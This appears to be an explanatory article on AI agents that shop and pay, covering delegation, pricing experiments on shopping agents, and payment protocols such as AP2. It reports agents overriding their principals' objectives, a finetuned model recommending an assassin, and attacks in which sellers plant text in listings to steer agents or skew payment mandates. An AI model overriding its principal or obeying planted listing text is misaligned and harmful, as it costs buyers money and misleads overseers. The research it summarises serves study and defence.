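# AI agents as economic actors: how they trade, what they do to markets, and who answers for them

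## What it means for an AI agent to be an economic actor

An AI agent is software, built on a large language model, that plans and acts towards a goal someone has given it. Some of its actions may be economic, such as searching for goods, bargaining, paying and, in a few cases, running a business. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. Some researchers use the term "agent-centric economy" for one in which agents would make many of the decisions to buy, sell, contract and allocate resources, with little human oversight. Economists, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about who would gain from such an economy and who should answer for an agent that cheats a customer or buys the wrong thing.

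### From language model to agent

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and produces more text. Developers first train it on a single task, predicting the next word, using an enormous body of writing. The ability to solve an equation or draft a contract emerges from that training without anyone programming it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, describes the workings of such networks as still largely mysterious. Developers then finetune the model. In one common method, people score the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards answers with higher predicted scores. In another, developers supply written principles and train the model to fit them. Providers usually also add standing instructions, hidden from the user, before whatever the user types.

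On its own, such a model only writes text. It becomes an agent when software gives it a goal in plain words and a list of tools, such as a web search, a browser and perhaps a payment function. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model works from when writing its next request. This loop runs until the model writes that the task is finished or some limit stops it. The software can also store notes and earlier results as memory and bring them back into the text, so that on Thursday the agent can take account of what a seller offered on Monday. Hadfield and Koh's early example was OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling.

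In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use economic research to illustrate the boundary between a tool and an agent. An economist who uses a search engine to find papers automates the retrieval but still does the reasoning. If she uploads papers and asks for a summary, the software works only on what she supplies. Google's Deep Research takes a research question, searches, evaluates what it finds, searches again and writes a report, without anyone approving the steps in between.

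Software was trading long before today's AI agents existed. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the auctions behind online advertising. While a web page loads, an exchange sends competing programs details of the viewer's device, the viewer's location and the page's contents. Each program calculates a bid, and the exchange picks a winner and returns the advertisement, all within 100 milliseconds. High-frequency trading programs do something similar with shares, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as far simpler than today's agents. A price-comparison bot is simpler still. It collects a listed product's prices from known sites and sorts them.

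Many conventional programs follow fixed rules, and some, such as advertising bidders, also learn from data, but people always decide in advance what kind of input a program accepts and what kind of output it can produce. An advertising bidder takes in a bid request and returns a price, so no one can ask it to find a quieter hotel. Shahidi and colleagues observe that Netflix's recommendation system cannot suggest a financial product either, even if viewing habits hint at which one would suit a user. An AI agent accepts any request its user can put into words, and it can respond with any action its tools allow. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) adds that earlier artificial agents in economics adapted through opaque numerical updates, whereas agents built on language models recall their own histories and revise their strategies by reflecting on them. Because agents are this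 flexible, nobody can list everything a user might ask, let alone test it all.

### Four degrees of delegation

The more a principal delegates to an AI agent, the more of an economic actor the agent is. For example, someone replacing a broken washing machine could hand over more or less of the purchase to an agent.

The agent may only advise. For example, a user asks for a machine under $600 that fits a 60-centimetre-wide gap. The agent reads specifications and reviews and suggests a few, and the user chooses, orders and pays. A bad recommendation does no harm until the user acts on it.

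With a browser and a means of payment, the agent can buy a machine, but only after the user approves. It first picks the machine, adds it to the basket and shows the user the seller, price and delivery date. The user does not see the forty machines the agent passed over.

When an agent buys within a mandate, the user no longer reviews the purchase before it is made. A mandate is a recorded statement of what a principal has authorised an agent to do, often with a cryptographic signature. In this example, it might allow the agent to spend up to $600 on a 60-centimetre machine from an established shop, with delivery by Friday. The user controls only these limits. The agent chooses which machine to buy and when, and pays while the user is at work.

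An agent that runs a business may sell as well as buy. If told to make money selling appliances, it might order washing machines from a wholesaler, set the price, write the listing, and decide whether a customer with a faulty machine gets a refund, all without a human requesting each transaction. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, imagined an agent that could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. According to *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc* (Hadfield, 2024), such an agent would need control of a bank account, the capacity to enter contracts, an online storefront, and a commercial reputation. It might also need to hire workers, create copies of itself for special tasks, and respond to legal claims.

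The literature often divides this range in two. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish advisory agents, which help people decide, from direct agents, which do the task. This may be the distinction that matters for prices, since an agent that buys is part of demand, while one that only recommends can just influence it. For payment and law, the difference between approval and mandate matters at least as much, because approval gives a human the chance to catch an error.

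A mandate also leaves the agent to judge how far its authority extends. If it finds an excellent machine that is over budget at $610, it could pass, overspend, or ask the user, but an agent that asks about everything saves its user very little. Shahidi and colleagues call the ability to judge when to act and when to defer "meta-rationality", and count it among the central problems in designing agents.

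### The principal–agent problem and the incomplete contract

Economists worried about delegation long before anyone delegated to software. A homeowner hires an estate agent who knows the market better than she does and earns, say, 2 per cent of the price. Another month of viewings might raise the price by $10,000, but only $200 of that would go to the agent, so the agent would rather sell today. This is the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you would wish when they know or see more than you do. The usual remedies are closer supervision and better-designed pay.

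Pay works less well as an incentive for AI agents than for human ones because, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, an AI agent gets nothing out of a commission. Hadfield and Koh think developers could in principle design AI agents without a motive to shirk. They worry instead that, although training pushes models towards an objective, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who finetuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also recommended hiring an assassin to a user with marital troubles, which it had not been trained to do.

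The user who instructs an AI agent is the principal, but the companies behind the agent have commercial interests of their own. The provider runs the agent service, and the developer trained the underlying model. OpenAI and Anthropic do both, while firms such as Harvey and Sierra build their agents on models that others trained. A shop that offers its customers a shopping agent may want it to favour the shop's own goods. Some of the conflict of interest in the estate agent's case therefore moves to the companies behind the AI agent.

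There is early evidence that the agent itself can be at odds with its principal. *Exploring Large Language Model based Intelligent Agents* (2024), a survey, reports an experiment in which Phelps and Ranson gave language-model agents a simple online shopping task and saw them override their principal's objectives. The models are now several generations old, so the result shows that the conflict can arise but not how often it does today.

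The second difficulty is that instructions are incomplete, which would be a problem even for a perfectly loyal agent. Nobody writes a complete contract, one that states what to do in every situation that could come up. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) explained why for long-term supply contracts. The buyer cannot forecast which of several courses he will want the supplier to take, so the contract sets limits and leaves "the exact details" until later. Employment works the same way. A worker agrees to obey directions within certain limits, and the employer gives those directions day by day. A mandate also sets limits and leaves details until later, but the principal may not be there to supply them.

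The washing-machine mandate specifies price, width, date and shop, but not noise, whether a refurbished machine will do, or who takes away the old one. Hadfield and Koh find the same gap in training, where the developer is the principal, the model is the agent, and the reward the developer specifies is the contract, which is also incomplete. An agent sent to buy a washing machine therefore interprets an incomplete instruction using a model trained with an incompletely specified reward.

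People get by with incomplete contracts because custom, law and common sense supply the missing terms. A neighbour buying a machine for you knows without being told not to buy it from a stranger's van. Hadfield and Koh consider it an open research question how to build AI agents with the same competence.

### Transaction costs

Delegation must offer some gain to justify this much trouble, and the standard account of that gain also goes back to Coase. As a student in the early 1930s, he was puzzled that firms exist. Economists taught that prices coordinate production, yet inside a company a workman changes departments because his boss tells him to, regardless of prices. Coase's answer was that using a market costs something. His Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991), lists these transaction costs: discovering prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, inspecting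 goods and settling disputes. Firms exist where giving orders costs less than using the market, and a trade does not happen if its transaction costs exceed the gain from it.

Suppose a buyer's usual shop charges $15 more for a washing machine than another shop does, but finding the other shop would take an hour that she values at $20. She stays with her usual shop. If an agent can do the search for ten cents, she switches, and the first shop has to reconsider its price. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost, which would shift the boundary between what firms make and what they buy.

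The ten cents leave out the costs of instructing an agent, checking its work and correcting its mistakes. These costs grow with the principal–agent problem and with the gaps in the instruction. The buyer comes out ahead if the agent saves more than this on dealing with the seller, and the difference will not be the same for washing machines as for houses.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of software as an economic actor predates the phrase "agent-centric economy". In October 2024, Hadfield wrote that AI companies were creating "entirely new actors". In *The Agentic Economy*, a Microsoft Research paper from May 2025, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues imagined every consumer with an assistant agent and every business with a service agent. They expect easier communication between consumers and businesses to reorganise markets, and the benefits to depend on whether agents may deal with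 one another freely or only inside closed platforms.

In July 2025, Yang and colleagues formally defined an "agent-centric economy" as one in which AI agents are "first-class economic actors" that exchange value, make strategic decisions and coordinate through markets with minimal human oversight. Under their definition, agents decide for themselves whether to bid, wait or collaborate; they meet through open mechanisms such as auctions; a running record of their performance describes what they can do; and they are paid according to their measured contribution. The paper proposes an auction platform based on this definition, and expects specialised agents that trade with one another to handle many tasks more economically than a single general model. That cost argument could weaken as general models get cheaper. The paper gives a stronger reason when it notes that many tasks involve several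 parties with separate interests, since a buyer and a seller would still have separate agents however good the underlying model became. Yang and colleagues conceded that the agents of mid-2025 were still mainly programmable tools.

Two surveys for the same economics handbook followed. Hadfield and Koh expect that agents able to carry out long, complex tasks may spread across the economy in the coming decade, and that institutions made for humans will need digital counterparts. Shahidi and colleagues expect a dramatic fall in transaction costs but leave open whether people will be better off. These are forecasts based on theory and early products, and some of the forecasters work for companies with a stake in the matter. Members of Rothschild's group work for Microsoft, and Fradkin, one of Shahidi's co-authors, works for Amazon.

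### The dispute over the word "actor"

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that agents should own assets, make binding agreements and trade as economic peers of humans. As long as a person holds the bank account or the cryptographic keys, agents "remain tools rather than participants". Xu's argument is partly practical. Card processors charge a minimum of around 30 cents, which rules out paying a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model, and no human could approve millions of such payments a day. Xu proposes using a blockchain, a shared ledger on which anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can hold and send money without a bank or an identity document.

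The other view is that an agent is an instrument. Shahidi and colleagues define agents as acting on behalf of human principals and treat the demand for them as derived, meaning that people have an agent compile a price list because they want to buy something. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe agents as a flexible kind of capital and want markets for them that people can steer.

An agent can hold money and still act only for someone else, so holding money does not decide between these views. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' scenarios, two assistants want the same holiday lodging for their users. One gives way in exchange for virtual currency, which it later spends on another of its user's requests. A harder problem for the peer view is that, as Xu grants, machines have no motivation of their own and someone outside must set their goals. The instrument view has a difficulty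 too, because an instruction as broad as "make $1 million" leaves so many decisions to the agent that it becomes hard to say whose they are.

In economics, an agent is a chooser with consistent preferences, and the evidence that language models fit this definition is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models behaved as a textbook agent would, as if they weighted the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chose the best option. They also cite later work that casts doubt on whether the models' preferences are stable.

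Some authors stand in between. *Dr. AGENTONOMICS* (2026) gives an agent "an economic existence of its own" but has people design, own and eventually transfer it, much as they would a company. A 2026 article with the same main title as the Microsoft paper, *The Agentic Economy*, describes economic action spreading across humans, agents and robots, and raises the question of where responsibility then lies. Hadfield calls agents actors in order to address that question, because a customer with faulty goods needs someone to sue. The customer could sue a registered person or business behind each agent, or the agent itself if it had legal personality and assets that a court could seize.

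## How an agent turns a person's wishes into purchases

An agent that buys the wrong washing machine may have gone wrong at any of several steps. The user states a wish, say a quiet machine for a small flat, under $600. The agent infers what she left out, perhaps that she wants a new machine and has no room for a top-loader. It then searches, reads the listings, ranks them and puts one in the basket. Inside the language model, these steps aren't separate. The model takes in the request and the listings as text or a screenshot and produces a choice, with stated reasons that may not be the real ones. Working out how the agent weighed noise against price therefore requires looking at many purchases.

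### What gets lost between user and agent

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, the user cannot state the full preference. Nobody could rank everything on Netflix, and a buyer may not know that she cares about vibration until the floor shakes. In the second, the user states the preference well enough, but the agent misreads it by making a bad inference or inventing a fact. Better models should reduce misreading, but they will help less with unstated preferences, which an agent can only guess at or ask about.

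The risk grows with the number of attributes that matter. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so her agent needs to learn only how much money she would give up to sell a month sooner. A buyer may care about the commute, schools, layout, age of the building and resale value, and would trade each against the others. Shahidi and colleagues expect the number of attributes to be a key predictor of where people adopt agents.

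### Liang's model of AI clones

Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, worked out how far errors across many attributes can undo the benefit of a large search. A clone here is software trained on one person's data to stand in for her, for instance in trial conversations on a dating platform. Liang also applies the model to hiring and home buying.

The model describes each person by *k* numbers, one for each attribute. The searcher has a value of zero for every attribute, and everyone else is at a random point within distance 1 of her. The closer someone is to her, the better the match. She can either meet *m* random people and choose the closest, or join a platform that holds clones of everyone, including her. Each clone has the real person's attributes plus a random error in each one, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ². The platform picks the person whose clone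 is closest to the searcher's clone, but the quality of the match depends on how close the real person is to her.

With a single attribute, the average distance to the best of *m* people is 1/(*m* + 1), which shrinks towards zero as she meets more people. A platform with unlimited candidates can always find a clone that coincides with hers, but two clones can coincide because their errors cancel a real difference, so the expected real distance stays above zero. If σ is 0.05, she finds a closer match on average by meeting 17 people in person than by using this platform. Liang proves that some finite number of meetings is always better than the platform, for any size of error and any number of attributes. When the number of attributes is large enough, she needs only two meetings.

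The drop to two comes from geometry. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so almost everyone is almost as far away as possible. With *k* attributes, the average distance to one random person is *k*/(*k* + 1), and choosing the better of two people reduces it by *k*/((2*k* + 1)(*k* + 1)). The clones' errors also add up across attributes. In Liang's simulation, with σ² at 0.05 and 10,000 candidates, meeting two people becomes better than using the platform at about 150 attributes. By then the combined error of a pair of clones typically has a length of nearly 4, while no real person is more than 1 away. The nearest clone is therefore near mainly by chance, and the person it represents is hardly a better match than someone picked at random.

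But the margin is tiny. At 150 attributes, Liang's formulas give an average distance from the searcher of 0.993 for one random person and 0.990 for the better of two, so neither method finds anyone much like the searcher. The clones' errors are also no longer small by the model's own standards, since each clone typically misses each attribute by about 0.22, while real people typically differ from the searcher by only about 0.08 on each. The model is good evidence that an enormous search can be almost worthless, but weaker evidence that meeting two people is a good substitute.

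Liang's model also assumes that the attributes are independent and matter equally. If a few attributes decide the match, or some predict the rest, the effective number of attributes falls and searching a large pool becomes valuable again. Liang cites studies suggesting that compatibility between people does not simplify in this way, but the appeal of a washing machine probably does. More accurate clones also help. For a fixed number of attributes, the expected distance between a person and their match on a platform with unlimited candidates falls to zero as the clones' errors vanish. While errors remain, if two groups of candidates differ only in clone accuracy, the platform in the model picks from the group with more accurate clones more than half the time, and almost always when there are many attributes.

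### The mock-shop experiments

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES to see what real agents buy. For each of eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, the shop displays eight products from Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and, because the user has named no requirements, an instruction to buy whatever would suit a typical person.

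Such a task has no right answer, so the researchers changed the page at random and measured how the choices changed. They generated 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products' positions and altering their prices, ratings and review counts. They also added three tags to products at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a low-stock warning.

They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying consumer choice. It gives each product a score *U*, the sum of the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews. The probability that the agent picks a product is exp(*U*) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick tag added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of being picked by about 2.9 and would raise a 10 per cent chance to 24.3 per cent. Comparing that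 1.06 with the effect of price shows that a seller could charge 92 per cent more with the tag than without it and lose no sales.

| Effect on a product that starts with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance with a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Chance with an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
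| Price rise that "Overall Pick" offsets | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that a move to the top row offsets | roughly 100% | roughly 100% | 17% |

The largest price figures are probably extrapolations, since the researchers made only modest changes to each listing. The effects of position do not depend on conversion into prices. All three models chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its share about fivefold, from 4.5 per cent. The Sponsored tag reduced sales at any given position, though a seller who pays for placement may still gain by moving up the page. A 1 per cent price rise cut demand by roughly 1.6 to 2.2 per cent, close to estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands.

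Other tests had a right answer. When eight listings were identical except that one was 1 per cent cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it 63.7 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 9.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.5 per cent. When the one difference was instead a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better-rated listing 28.7 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. The newer models almost always followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand, but had more trouble with what the user left unstated.

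These habits vary by model, so switching models can change what an agent buys. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one particular Fitbit watch in 45 per cent of trials, while the other two models bought it in about 25 per cent. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. Neither telling an agent to ignore position nor replacing the screenshot with a plain data list made much difference. Telling it to prioritise price worked much better, making it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's endorsement.

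### What changed with newer models

In a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues cover Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again report that the models are less likely to choose sponsored products and much more likely to choose products the shop endorses, and that the effect of a product's position differs between models.

ACES excluded models that reason at length before answering, but the amount of reasoning affects how much a listing's position matters. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people do, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of being inspected by less than it does with people. Unlike people, the agents inspected the listings in the middle least. Position affected their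 choices mostly at low reasoning effort, so a provider that reduces reasoning to save money may make its agent easier to sway by layout.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same choices between New York hotels, showing each set of options in two orders to test whether the models favoured the first one listed. Five small open models picked the first option 88 to 100 per cent of the time, so whoever orders the listings can largely determine what such an agent books. Kireyev links this to Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents strongly favoured the first offer they received.

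The other 23 models read the options, but they weighed price against quality differently. On identical tasks, the average price of the chosen room ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini. Kireyev also estimated that, at a typical rate of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for one extra point on a ten-point review score, compared with $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano. These amounts change with the format of the question, but the order of the models holds. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict whether they favoured low prices or quality. A traveller who says only "under $400" leaves that trade-off to whichever model the provider uses.

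In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a separate system for such experiments, ABxLab, which alters prices, ratings, order and wording. These changes also caused large and predictable shifts in agents' choices. Across these studies, newer models make fewer plain errors and, when they reason more, are less influenced by position, but models still differ in what they value.

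### How sellers write for agents

Sellers can learn these habits as easily as researchers can. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI agent a product's listing and its competitors' sales, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. Rewritten products gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, while a few had very large ones, such as a 23.6-point gain for a phone cover. Each rewrite was a single attempt, and only one seller in each market changed its description.

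A product's share of sales is a poor measure of a strong sales pitch because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured persuasion in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one promotional sentence to the first, and raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. They took this price increase as the value of the sentence. They ran 113,472 trials, mostly on older models such as GPT-4o, and switched the products' positions throughout.

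Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95 per cent of choices at equal prices, but the price premium they commanded ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. Some of this influence may be reasonable. A claim that thousands of customers bought a product is informative if true, and a careful human might pay something for it. But describing how many buyers keep a product, rather than how many return it, adds no information, and that rewording commanded one of the largest premiums.

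*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) found that promotional text planted in what an agent reads while it searches could steer more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More reasoning made little or no difference for most models, and it strengthened the effect when Gemini was choosing food supplements. This contrasts with Wadi and Ma's result on position, possibly because extra reasoning helps an agent avoid being swayed by a page's layout but gives it no independent way to check a claim.

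Sellers as a group may gain nothing from manipulating AI assistants. Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which crafted web pages made AI search assistants promote one product and disparage its rivals. Each seller had a reason to do this, but as more sellers did, the assistants recommended every product less often.

### When mistakes reach market prices

When an agent picks the second-best machine for a buyer, she bears the loss and the market is otherwise unaffected. Hadfield and Koh ask when the harm spreads further. They start from the Arrow–Debreu model, an idealised economy without trading frictions, where competitive prices reflect what people want relative to what is available. Agents move real markets closer to this ideal by making search easier, but move them away from it when their choices differ from what users want.

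According to Hadfield and Koh, agents' mistakes do not affect prices if two conditions hold. The market must be large enough that no single buyer moves the price, and the mistakes must be independent and average out to zero. If some agents overrate quiet machines and as many underrate them, total demand for quiet machines hardly changes. The shopping experiments suggest that the second condition often fails. A model's bias towards the top row or a shop's endorsement affects everyone who uses that model, so it does not average out across its users. Prices could then rise for goods with well-placed listings, whatever buyers want. The experiments used mock markets, so the effect on real prices is unknown.

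Distorted demand can help consumers as a group if it leads a seller to cut its price. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) study a seller with market power who sets the price after someone has altered how much buyers appear to value the product. Suppose a subscription costs nothing to supply, six people value it at $10 and four value it at $5.50. The seller earns $60 by charging $10 and only $55 by charging $5.50, so the price is $10 and nobody gains from buying. Now suppose the other four people use agents that overrate the subscription and will pay up to $6.50. The seller can earn $65 by selling to all ten at $6.50, so it cuts the price. The first six buyers save $3.50 each, or $21 in total, and the other four overpay by $1 each, or $4 in total, which leaves consumers as a group $17 better off.

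The benefit depends on who controls the distortion. If the seller could make the six keen buyers' agents overvalue the subscription at $13, it would charge $13 and those buyers would lose $3 each. Dai and Koh calculate that a seller gains roughly twice as much profit from advertising when it can tailor the distortion to different buyers as it does from a uniform campaign, and that tailoring hurts consumers. The seller tactics measured so far look more like this case than the helpful one, since each seller writes to raise demand for its own product. The distortion also helps buyers only if the seller has room to cut its price, which a firm in a fiercely competitive market does not have.

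### When to stop and ask

Hadfield and Koh treat the way an agent fills gaps in its instructions as a design choice, and one option is to ask the user. An agent should ask when the answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the user would reject a refurbished machine, and a wrong guess would cost her $100, guessing costs her $20 on average, so a question that takes $2 worth of her attention is worth asking. If the chance is 1 per cent, guessing costs her only $1 on average, and the agent should buy without asking.

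This calculation requires the agent to know how likely it is to be wrong, and there is reason to doubt that it does. When Allouah and colleagues read the explanations for failed purchases, they found that some models had described all eight listings as identical, and an agent that misses a difference cannot ask about it. Other models identified the best listing and then bought another without giving a reason. Kireyev found that capable models are consistent, but a model can place the same value on a review point every time without knowing what this traveller would pay for one.

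None of these studies directly measures how well agents judge when to ask the user a question. ACES told its agents to use their best judgement and buy, *PriceBench* required them to choose a hotel, and Buecheler and colleagues accepted only a one-word answer. A better test would let the agent ask the user questions, penalize it for each one, and compare the result with what the user wanted.

Such a test would also have to cover which questions the agent asks. An agent with a commercial tie to a maker of quiet machines could ask about noise and never mention running costs, and the user would choose freely but on skewed criteria. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this possibility with simulated shoppers. It also cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 human participants. Active persuasion in conversation led many more people to choose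 a sponsored e-book than ordinary search placement did. When participants could later swap the book for a dollar, those steered by the conversation were not significantly less likely to keep it.

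## How an agent is authorised to pay

When someone buys a $580 washing machine online by card, the shop sends the card number to its payment processor, which passes it through a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves or declines the payment within seconds. If it approves, the money reaches the shop later, in a step called settlement. Everyone in the chain assumes that the person using the card wants the machine.

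That assumption fails if she gives the number to an AI agent. The agent could spend up to her whole credit limit at any shop that takes cards, and only a sentence in its instructions would limit it to $600. Payment designs for agents therefore replace the card number with a more limited credential. The designs differ in how much this credential proves about what the buyer approved.

### ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks' tokens

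In the simplest arrangement, the buyer approves each purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced such a system on 13 November, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. The buyer adds her card once. When the agent has filled a basket, she checks the items, the total and the card, and approves with her face or fingerprint. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent pays with the token and the charge goes to the real card, whose number neither the agent nor the shop sees. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), each approval also creates a record of the purchase, and the buyer keeps her usual right to dispute a charge, for example if the product is defective.

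The shop still has to let the agent in, and many retailers tuned their defences to stop automated checkout. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that they now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. OpenAI asks them to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method of checking signed requests from bots. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also puts a signed identity into an agent's web requests, according to Eco, a stablecoin company. The shop can use such a signature to check whose agent is making the request, but not what the buyer asked for. A fraud filter may still decline the payment after the shop admits the agent.

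### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe built the Agentic Commerce Protocol around a limited-use payment token. OpenAI sends the buyer's card details to the merchant's payment processor, along with an allowance that sets the limits. The protocol's *Delegate payment* gives the example of an allowance for one payment of up to $100, to one merchant, for one checkout session, before a set time. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI forwards to the merchant to complete the sale. Under the protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its processor remain responsible for settlement, refunds and chargebacks (charges reversed through the buyer's bank).

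A thief could do little with such a token. But the example request contains a card number, an allowance and a fraud score, and no signature from the buyer, so the processor has to take OpenAI's word that she approved the purchase. The card's bank may not be able to check with her either. 3-D Secure lets the bank ask a buyer to confirm a purchase, but Worldpay, a payment processor, does not offer it with these tokens.

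### Google's signed mandates

Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to give the other parties to a payment evidence that the buyer approved it. AP2 relies on digital signatures. Someone who holds a private key can sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent builds the order, the merchant fulfils it, a credential provider supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor takes the money. The fifth role is the "trusted surface", the screen on which the buyer reads and approves. It must not run on a language model, because AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker. If the buyer is present, the purchase goes as follows:

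1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of the order.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. Both contain a hash of the signed order, a short string that would come out differently if anyone changed the order. The Checkout Mandate is for the shop. The Payment Mandate is for those who handle the money, and states the amount, payee and card.
3. The trusted surface shows the buyer both mandates, and signs them when she approves.
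4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against the order it signed. Its processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If someone raises the price after step 3, or attaches the payment to a different order, the hashes no longer match and the purchase fails.

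A buyer who will be away signs "open" mandates instead, which contain limits rather than a finished order. They also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. When the agent has built an order, it signs the final mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The shop and the credential provider then use ordinary code, not a language model, to check the order and the payment against the buyer's limits. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, either can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve in person.

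The available limits are fairly crude. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can restrict the amount, the total budget, the payees, the cards, the number and frequency of payments, and the payment date. The *Checkout Mandate* can restrict the merchants and list acceptable products by identification number. A buyer who wants a 60-centimetre machine from an established shop therefore has to sign a list of models and a list of shops. Because the agent drafts both lists, the document meant to constrain it already reflects its interpretation of her wishes.

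No one except the agent and the buyer needs to see everything. The shop sees the order and only the limits that apply to it. The payment side sees the amount and the payee, but cannot work out the order from its hash. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) notes that AP2 does not change how the card network and the bank process a payment. The bank may therefore see $580 going to an appliance shop and nothing about what the buyer authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports this problem from a banking conference in November. AP2 does not yet have an automatic way to retrieve the order during a dispute, which its designers have left to a later version.

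### Where the checks can fail

AP2 protects a mandate after someone has signed it. Aviv and colleagues studied what can go wrong before that. A dishonest seller can plant text in a product listing that leads the agent to draft the wrong mandate, so the seller doesn't need to forge a signature. The researchers catalogued 48 threats and scored each out of ten by averaging its conventional severity with a measure of how much the agent's autonomy makes it worse, then taking off 3 per cent because the attacks were only demonstrations. Poisoning what the agent reads before signing got 8.3 and 6.5 on the two measures, for a final score of 7.2, just inside the "high" band. Seven other threats also reached that band.

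The scores depend on judgement, but the team also carried out attacks on a test system, covering all eight high-risk threats. Some risks depend on how a company sets up the protocol. If the buyer's agent and the shop's agent get their product data from the same server, one compromised server can give both agents false data. If a marketplace signs the order, the buyer may not learn which of its sellers supplied the goods.

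The signature on a mandate may not be the buyer's own. AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after the buyer approves, and allows one company to fill all five of the protocol's roles. A mandate signed by the provider shows only that the provider vouches for the buyer's consent. That may satisfy a shop, but it is weak evidence if the buyer's complaint is against the provider.

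Ambiguous units pose a more mundane risk. AP2 defines the cap on a single payment in cents, but the example under that definition is 100.50. The specification gives no unit for the total budget, whose example is 1000.00. If one program wrote a $5,000 budget as 500,000 cents and another read the figure as dollars, the limit would be a hundred times too high.

Stopping an agent that has gone wrong is harder than limiting it in advance. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, from a banking standards group, criticises AP2 for having no way to revoke an agent's authority while it is running. BIAN is promoting its own protocol, and its criticism uses the terms of AP2's first version. In the current version, AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* allows credential providers, networks and processors to cancel tokens they have already issued. Mandates can also expire quickly, but the one in the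 example lasts an hour, which is a long time for software that can place an order in seconds.

### Stablecoin payments over the web

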